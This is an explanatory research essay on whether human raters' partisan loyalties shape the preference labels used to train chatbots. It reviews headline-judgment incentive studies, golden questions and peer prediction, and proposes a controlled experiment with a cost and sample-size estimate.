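*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) examines labels for posts about US elections. Republicans and independents were more likely to label posts as conspiracy, sensationalism or speculation, but conservatives used the "speculation" label less often than liberals did. Most Republicans are conservatives, so if loyalty to one side drove these labels, the two groups should show the same pattern. The associations were generally small, and some may reflect differences in how people use the words.

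*When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2025), a broader comparison, found that labels differed with labelers' political identity and gender for both American images and Dutch texts, so the gap is not limited to American party politics. The article considers adjusting labels for who gave them, weighting them to match the population, or modeling each group separately. As with balancing a pool of raters, the right choice depends on whether the groups differ in sincere taste or in expressive responding.

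### Working backward from the model

If chatbots lean left, that may not mean the raters who helped train them leaned left or were more willing to cheer for the left. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on data meant to teach truthfulness instead of on people's preferences, and the models still tended to score left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

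Reward models trained on ordinary preference labels showed a similar lean. But if a reward model can lean left without being trained on preference labels, its lean is weak evidence about the labelers' politics. The lean could come from the underlying language model's pretraining text or from something in the truthfulness data.

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a later study, compared the internal activity of Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and match human preferences. In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in the trained model's internal activity that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. In the later study, both versions of the model completed 84 unfinished sentences.

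Before the training, the model often took a side, though not always the same one. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege" and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster". After the training, it described arguments on both sides, and its scores on the partisan pattern covered less than a quarter of their earlier range. The pattern was still there, but Tam found that it no longer seemed to drive what the model wrote.

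This result fits with Hall's finding that people in both parties prefer balanced answers. It would be surprising if raters had mostly rewarded replies that sounded like their own side. But Meta also trained the model on example replies, which may have made it sound neutral whatever the raters chose.

Tam suspects that the left lean in earlier studies came partly from their tests. A model that may only agree or disagree with a statement has to take a side, even if it would otherwise describe both. That can't fully explain Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's findings, because their participants read written answers and many still saw a left slant. Tam also examined one model and judged its neutrality from its text and internal activity, whereas Westwood, Grimmer and Hall relied on how thousands of people saw the answers of many models.

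### The missing experiment

No published study appears to randomly vary raters' incentives while they label political AI outputs, or to give only some raters another way to express their views. Research on preference labels is therefore roughly where survey research was when Bartels wrote in 2002, in that it has found gaps between political groups but has no experiments to explain them.

The most closely related experiment involved other kinds of text. In a 2019 study described by Thebault-Spieker and colleagues, Hube and colleagues gave Mechanical Turk workers subjective labeling tasks and found more bias among those with stronger opinions. The researchers tried three remedies: a reminder that bias was possible, personalized nudges, and a method that asks workers to predict others' answers.

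## How to test for expression in preference labels, and how to reduce it

In the closest experiments, participants judged the accuracy of news headlines. Like raters, they judged short texts one after another, many of them political. But a headline is either accurate or not, so researchers could pay participants for correct judgments, which is rarely possible with preference labels.

### Paying people to judge headlines

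Rathje and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information*, ran four experiments with 3,364 Americans. All four used the same 16 headlines, half true and half false. In an earlier test, eight of the headlines had been more believable to Democrats and the other eight to Republicans. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group could earn $1 for judging at least 15 headlines correctly or 50 cents for 13 or 14.

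Partisan bias is the number of congenial headlines a person judged true minus the number of uncongenial headlines they judged true. In the first experiment, this averaged 1.91 without payment and 1.31 with payment, a 31% reduction. The other experiments produced similar reductions, close to the one-third average for payments in surveys. The table shows the percentage of each kind of headline that people judged true across all four experiments.

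| Headline | Without payment | With payment |
|---|---|---|
| Congenial, true | 61.9 | 66.9 |
| Congenial, false | 32.3 | 31.3 |
| Uncongenial, true | 37.4 | 51.7 |
| Uncongenial, false | 12.4 | 15.5 |

Most of the improvement came from true headlines that were bad for the participant's side. Payment made people much more willing to accept these, but hardly any better at rejecting false headlines that suited them. If raters respond in the same way, payment will make them give more credit to sound replies from the other side, but it won't help them much to find flaws in replies they like.

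The experiments don't clearly show whether people misreported their beliefs or reasoned their way to the answers they liked. In the second experiment, only 4.5% of the people who weren't offered money for accuracy admitted to calling a headline true or false because they liked or disliked it. That could mean that reasoning toward a liked answer was more common than misreporting, or that people don't like to admit to misreporting. People who were offered money spent about 16 seconds on each headline, compared with about 14 for those who weren't. The difference fits slightly more careful thinking, but 16 seconds leaves little time to look things up.

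Payment may also have led people to guess what the researchers wanted, since the instructions said nonpartisan fact-checkers had decided the correct answers. Only 2.6% of paid participants said they had answered against their beliefs to earn the money, but this figure is also self-reported.

Other evidence suggests that biased reasoning persists even when people are paid for accuracy. In Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* (2020), people guessed the answer to a factual question and then read a message that the true answer was higher or lower than their guess. They earned more for accurately judging whether the message came from a source that always told the truth or one that never did. Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be above or below their guess learns nothing about the source from the message. But people rated messages that favored their party as 9.1 percentage points more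 likely to be true than messages that favored the other party.

Rathje and colleagues also tested a financial incentive that drew attention to party loyalty. Some participants in the second experiment could earn up to $1 for predicting which headlines members of their own party would like on social media. They then judged whether each headline was accurate. The researchers scored accuracy as the number of true headlines a person accepted minus the number of false headlines they accepted.

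| Payment for | Accuracy score | Partisan bias |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.02 | 1.72 |
| Accurate judgments | 3.01 | 1.26 |
| Predicting the party's reaction | 1.78 | 1.76 |
| Both | 2.42 | not reported separately |

Predicting the party's reaction clearly reduced accuracy in judging headlines among people who were also paid for accurate judgments. Among the others, the difference between 2.02 and 1.78 could be due to chance. The prediction task had no detectable effect on partisan bias.

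An appeal to accuracy worked less well than money. In the fourth experiment, some participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false stories hurts a person's reputation, and were told they would get a score at the end. Their partisan bias was 1.51, which was not significantly different from the control group's 1.75. The paid group's was 1.22. Participants who read the appeal also accepted more uncongenial true headlines than the control group, 44% compared with 35%. A developer could easily show raters a similar message, but could promise a score only on items with known answers.

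An earlier, smaller experiment had similar results. Jakesch, Koren and colleagues (2019), in *The Role of Source, Headline and Expressive Responding in Political News Evaluation*, found significant expressive responding among about 400 Americans, mainly those on the right. According to Lefkowitz (2019), in *People admit they trust news stories that contradict their views*, participants had 15 seconds to judge each of 16 headlines. Four were political, all of them true, with two favoring each side. Half of the participants could earn $1.60 by getting at least 12 of the 16 right, and they were more willing than the other half to accept the headlines that favored the opposing side.

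This bonus gave people little reason to be honest about politics, because they could earn it by judging the 12 other headlines correctly. If it still changed their political answers, either their wish to cheer for their side wasn't very strong or they didn't work out how the bonus applied. The experiment also had no false political headlines, so it can't show whether paid participants became better judges or just said "true" more often. The later experiments by Rathje and colleagues included false headlines, and payment raised acceptance of uncongenial headlines far more when they were true.

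Payment also reduced partisan bias more among conservatives than among liberals in the later experiments. Conservatives started with much more of it, 2.55 compared with 1.16. The two sides can therefore differ in how expressive they are on the same task. But these figures depend on which headlines the researchers chose, so conservative raters may not be more expressive about chatbot replies.

### Hiding names and requiring evidence

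Developers could try to reduce expression by changing what raters see, for example by hiding the name of the company behind each reply so that raters can't reward a company they like or punish one they dislike. Both teams tested something similar with news sources. Jakesch and colleagues randomly attributed each headline to the New York Times or Fox News, and the source mattered much less than whether the headline suited the participant's politics. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, some people saw headlines without a source. Their partisan bias averaged 1.75 without payment, the same as for people who saw sources, and payment reduced it by about the same amount in both groups.

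However, hiding the sources made people less accurate, because a familiar name helps them distinguish real news from fake. A chatbot's name is probably a weaker clue to whether a particular reply is accurate, so raters lose little by not seeing it. But the headline experiments suggest that hiding names won't reduce expression much if raters can tell from the text which side a reply favors.

Another approach is to make raters look for evidence. In *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) asked liberal and conservative raters to judge whether 374 news-like articles were misleading. One group only read each article before judging it. A second also had to search for evidence and submit a link to the best they found. A third read the article and reviewed links that others had submitted, without searching themselves.

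Liberals and conservatives disagreed less when they searched for evidence or reviewed other people's links than when they only read the article. Searching brought their judgments closest to those of journalists. When raters searched for evidence, a panel of at least 16 predicted another journalist's ratings better than three journalists did.

Searching online to check false news articles can also make people more likely to believe them, as Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) found in five experiments reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. *Testing the effect of information on discerning the veracity of news* reports that encouraging people to search increased their belief in both true and false news. Search engines may return poor evidence for a false claim, especially a new one. Raters in the study by Resnick and colleagues had to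 choose and submit a link, which may have made them assess what they found more carefully, but the studies also used different articles.

For preference labels, it may be safer to collect good evidence once and show it to every rater. Raters would then share any mistakes in that evidence, so closer agreement between the parties wouldn't prove that the labels had improved. Requiring evidence may still improve labels, but it's a poor test for expression because it changes what people know. If the partisan gap shrinks, the developer can't tell whether raters had been expressing their loyalties or had sincerely believed different things.

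### Bonuses on items with known answers

A developer can mix a few comparisons with known answers, often called golden questions, into a rater's ordinary work and pay a bonus for getting them right. Raters who can't tell which comparisons affect the bonus have a reason to be careful with all of them.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, tried this with 90 people from Prolific. Each person saw nine pairs of chatbot replies and chose the safer one in each. Two pairs were golden questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half their basic pay. For half of the raters, these two pairs looked like the others, while for the rest they included an instruction to choose a particular reply, which is a common attention check.

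| Golden questions | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who passed | Accuracy on other pairs, raters who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Look like other pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Include an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions were somewhat better at identifying careful raters, but the comparison isn't quite fair. One of the pairs with an instruction required raters to choose a reply that suggested ways to humiliate a former partner online, although their task was to pick the safer reply. Someone who judged safety carefully but overlooked the instruction would have failed. The experiment also can't show whether the bonus made raters more careful, because every rater could earn it.

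Liu and colleagues also studied a mathematical model in which raters put in just enough effort to pass. In this model, adding golden questions slowly brings the developer closer to the ideal result. With n golden questions, the shortfall is roughly proportional to 1/√(n log n), so going from 10 questions to 100 makes it about 4.5 times smaller.

The main difficulty with political replies is the answer key. Liu and colleagues took their golden questions from pairs on which a reward model's confidence exceeded 99.99%. That saves work, but a reward model is trained on earlier raters' labels. If those raters leaned to one side, the key could share their bias, and the bonus would pay new raters to reproduce it. A Republican who thinks the key is biased can still earn the bonus by guessing what the company wants.

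A bonus therefore needs an answer key that both parties accept. One solution is to pay it on pairs where one reply contains a mistake that anyone can check against the user's prompt. If the user pastes in a table and one reply misreports a number from it, Democrats and Republicans should agree on which reply is wrong. But paying for these pairs may not change how raters label the others. A rater who finds no such mistake in either reply can guess that the pair carries no bonus and choose the reply that sounds more like her party.

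Developers can also check raters without an answer key by asking them to label some pairs twice. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, found that this can require fewer checks than comparing a rater with an expert. For three of the four datasets they examined, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 of a rater's labels to assess that rater reasonably well, even under favorable assumptions. But they model each label as either careful or random, so a rater who consistently chooses her own side would count as careful.

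### Paying raters for how their answers compare

Peer prediction pays raters according to the statistical relation between their answers, so it needs no answer key. The simplest rule would pay two raters whenever they agree, but they could then earn the maximum by always clicking on the first reply. In 2013, the computer scientists Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a rule that prevents this by subtracting the agreement one would expect on unrelated items. A simple version is:

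payment = $1 if two raters agree on a pair they both judged − $1 if they give the same answer on two different pairs

Raters answer "first" or "second" to show which reply they chose. Suppose the better reply comes first half of the time, and an honest rater identifies it 80% of the time. Two honest raters agree on a shared pair with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. On two different pairs, they give the same answer half of the time. Each therefore earns an average of 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18, or 18 cents. Two raters who always click on the first reply give the same answer on both shared and different pairs, so each earns 1 − 1 = 0.

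Suppose one reply in every pair sounds Democratic and the other Republican, in random order, and neither side's replies are better on average. Two raters who always choose the Democratic-sounding reply agree on every shared pair, but their answers match only half the time when they rate different pairs. They earn 50 cents each, nearly three times as much as two honest raters. The table shows the average payment, in cents, to Maya, the hypothetical Democratic rater.

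| Maya's choices | Other rater is honest | Other rater always chooses Democratic-sounding reply | Other rater always chooses Republican-sounding reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Always Democratic-sounding | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| Always Republican-sounding | 0 | −50 | 50 |

If Maya expects the other rater to be honest, she earns most by answering honestly. If she expects a loyal Democrat, she earns most by being loyal too, even if she would otherwise have answered honestly. Pairing her with a Republican removes that incentive only if she expects him to be honest. If she expects him to answer out of party loyalty, she earns most by choosing the replies he likes. The rule rewards any pattern, including party loyalty, that raters share and that varies from pair to pair.

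Asking raters to think about their peers may help even without this kind of rule. In 2011, Aaron Shaw, John Horton and Daniel Chen tested a range of social and financial incentives on workers from an online labor market, who answered questions about a website's content. Workers were more accurate when they had to think about how their peers would respond and also had money at stake. Most other incentives had little effect.

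That task gave workers little reason to take a political side. Thinking about other people's answers may have improved their work by making them pay attention, or by reminding them that their own first impression might be unusual. On a political task, it could remind a rater of what her side expects. In the experiment with headlines, paying people to predict their own party's reaction made their judgments less accurate. A developer who tries this should therefore probably ask what raters in general, or someone from the other party, would choose. No one appears to have tested whether either question makes political labels less expressive.

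### Asking whether the rater agrees

Researchers could also ask raters whether they agree with a reply before asking them to judge its quality. Political scientists have used this unasked-question technique in surveys. Maya could say that she agrees with reply A and then choose B as more helpful, without seeming to oppose a higher minimum wage.

In *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju proposed a similar pair of questions for a different purpose. Workers would follow written guidelines to label statements about topics such as abortion as "biased" or "neutral", and then give their own opinions. Hube and colleagues expected people to call statements neutral more often when they agreed with them. Asking for opinions afterward works well for measuring this link, since the question can't affect labels already given.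 To reduce expression, raters would need to give their opinions first, or at least know that they would be asked.

Labelers' opinions on the topic are also more informative than their party membership. Some Democrats oppose a $15 minimum wage, and treating them as supporters hides part of the relationship between opinions and labels. But even a strong relationship could arise because labelers sincerely prefer responses they agree with.

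The technique is cheap and needs no answer key, but it may not work well. In surveys, unasked questions reduced the partisan gap by only about a third as much as payment did, on average. The technique could also create the problem it is meant to solve, by drawing a rater's attention to which reply sounds like her side when she might otherwise have paid more attention to whether the reply was clear.

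If the partisan gap does shrink, it may be because raters now interpret "helpful" differently, a problem that also affects the dating profile experiments. This seriously complicates estimating how many labels were expressive, though a developer who only wants labels that are less affected by agreement would still welcome the smaller gap. Giving all raters the same definition of "helpful" beforehand would reduce the problem.

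### Balanced pools

Recruiting as many Republicans as Democrats can keep either side from dominating the labels, but the average doesn't show whether anyone was expressing loyalty. If 60% of Democrats choose reply A and 60% of Republicans choose reply B, each reply gets half of the labels, as it would if everyone had clicked at random. Developers should therefore record each rater's party and look at the two groups separately. They should ask about party only after the labeling, so the question doesn't make raters think about politics while they work.

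Even the separate figures have more than one explanation. Resnick and colleagues note that when two groups of raters disagree, the judgments alone can't show whether one group is biased or knows more about the subject. Suppose conservatives rate an article about farming as accurate and liberals rate it as misleading. Conservatives may be defending their side, or more of them may know about farming. A balanced average falls between the two groups' ratings in both cases, which makes the judgment worse if one group knows more.

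Balancing also works poorly when one side is more expressive than the other, which the headline experiments suggest can happen.

### A decisive experiment

None of these tools alone can show how much expression there is in preference labels. A decisive experiment would need pairs of replies in which one reply favors the labeler's party and the other is better. It would also need a standard of quality that neither party disputes.

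Suppose a user pastes in an invented budget estimate that a $15 minimum wage would raise pay for 10 million workers and eliminate 1 million jobs. The user asks for a summary of the likely effects. The Democratic-sounding reply supports the raise but puts the job losses at 100,000. The Republican-sounding reply opposes the raise and reports both figures correctly. In a second version, the Democratic-sounding reply reports both figures correctly, and the Republican-sounding reply puts the number of workers who would get higher pay at only 1 million.

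Anyone can find the mistake by looking back at the prompt, so raters don't have to search for information or trust official statistics. The researchers would write pairs like this on many topics, with the mistake equally often on each side. They would tell all raters to choose the better reply and that reporting the user's figures correctly matters most. They would then randomly assign raters to four groups:

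- Standard instructions and a flat fee.
- An accuracy payment, announced before raters see the replies, for choosing the reply without the mistake.
- The same payment, announced only after raters have read the prompt and replies and these have disappeared from the screen.
- A flat fee and a question about whether they agree with each reply, before they choose the better one.

Researchers have used late announcements with data about gun control, but participants could rework the numbers after they heard about the money. Removing the text prevents this. Each rater in the late group can still provide only one useful label, because once she has heard the announcement, she will read every later pair with the money in mind.

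Each explanation predicts a different pattern of changes in the partisan gap, compared with the group that gets standard instructions.

| Explanation | Payment announced early | Payment announced late | Agreement question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | Smaller gap | Smaller gap | Smaller gap |
| Congenial inference | Smaller gap | Little change | Little change |
| Sincere taste | Smaller gap | Smaller gap | Little change |

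If Maya is misreporting, she notices the wrong figure in the Democratic-sounding reply but chooses that reply anyway. Money can change her choice even if she hears about it late, because she already knows which reply has the error. Letting her first say that she agrees with the Democratic-sounding reply may also be enough for her to choose the other one.

If congenial inference is the explanation, Maya misses the wrong figure because she skims the reply she likes. Offering her money before she reads it gives her a reason to read closely. Offering it once the reply is off the screen can't help her find the mistake, and neither can asking whether she agrees with the reply.

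If her choice reflects sincere taste, she notices the mistake but still thinks a reply that sides with low-paid workers is better. Either payment can persuade her to choose the other reply, since the money depends on accuracy, not on what she likes. Stating her opinion first doesn't change which reply she likes.

Payment alone therefore can't distinguish misreporting from sincere taste. Telling them apart depends on the agreement question, but that is the weakest treatment, so raters could still be misreporting even if the gap stayed the same in that group. The instructions help because they specify what should matter most, which leaves less room for taste. A rater who still puts politics first is at least not following the developer's standard.

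Late payment isn't a perfect test of congenial inference either. Maya may have noticed the mistake in the reply she likes but decided that a clumsy sentence in the other was worse. A late offer could make her reconsider. To check how often raters miss the mistake, the researchers could end by offering everyone a small payment for saying which reply had the wrong figure. If most of those who chose the faulty reply answer correctly, missing the mistake can't explain most of their choices.

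### What it would cost

Payments and other treatments shrank the average partisan gap in surveys from about 19 percentage points to 14, so the experiment should be able to detect a change of 5 points. It compares the gap in two groups of raters, and each gap is itself a difference between two percentages. When about half of people choose each reply, a percentage based on n independent labels has a variance of 0.25/n. The variances of the four percentages add up:

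variance of the change = 4 × 0.25/n = 1/n

The standard error is therefore 1/√n. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change at the usual 5% significance level, the true change must be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting 2.8/√n equal to 0.05 gives

n = (2.8/0.05)² = 3,136

That is about 3,100 labels for each party in each group. With two parties and four groups, the experiment needs about 25,000 labels.

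Those labels have to be independent, but labels from the same person are correlated. If that correlation is 0.1 and each rater gives ten labels, the researchers need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many labels. That is about 6,000 labels from 600 people for each party in each group, and 600 people are far easier to organize than 3,100. This doesn't work for the late payment group, where each person supplies one label.

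Suppose the researchers collect one label from each of 25,000 people. If the task takes three minutes and pays $12 an hour, basic pay comes to about $15,000, before bonuses and the recruitment platform's fees. AI companies and many universities could afford that. Finding about 12,500 Republicans may be harder. In Ali and colleagues' study of ratings on gender-related prompts, only 19% of participants placed themselves on the conservative side.

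Telling the explanations apart can take many more labels than finding an effect. Suppose early payment reduces the gap by 5 points and late payment reduces it by 2.5. The experiment must then detect a 2.5-point difference between the two effects. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many labels, or about 12,500 for each party in each payment group. With only 3,100, early payment might have a significant effect and late payment an insignificant one just by chance, so that result wouldn't show that the raters had missed the errors. A sensible plan would be to start with standard instructions and early payment, then add the other groups if the gap shrinks enough to be worth explaining.

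### From checkable errors to questions of value

Even a clear result might not apply to the political labels that developers worry about most. Many of those labels come from pairs in which neither reply contains a mistake, so a rater can choose the reply that sounds like her side without ignoring an obvious fault.

Expression could therefore be more common on questions of value than the experiment suggests, because the rater gives up less by doing it. But misreporting in the strict sense could be rarer, because a rater who never decided that the other reply was better has no such judgment to conceal. Sincere taste should also matter more.

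Raters who have learned that many replies contain a wrong number may also focus on finding mistakes and pay less attention to politics. The experiment would then underestimate how partisan their labels are in ordinary work. Mixing in pairs without mistakes would make the task more realistic.

Researchers can't pay for the correct answer to a question of value, but they can ask raters whether they agree with a reply before asking which is better. Pairs with mistakes could be used to compare this method with payment. If the agreement question reduced the gap on those pairs about as much as early payment did, there would be more reason to trust it on pairs without mistakes. If it had little effect where payment had a large one, it would be a poor way to measure expression on questions of value, and a developer would still not know how much of the gap on those questions was sincere.
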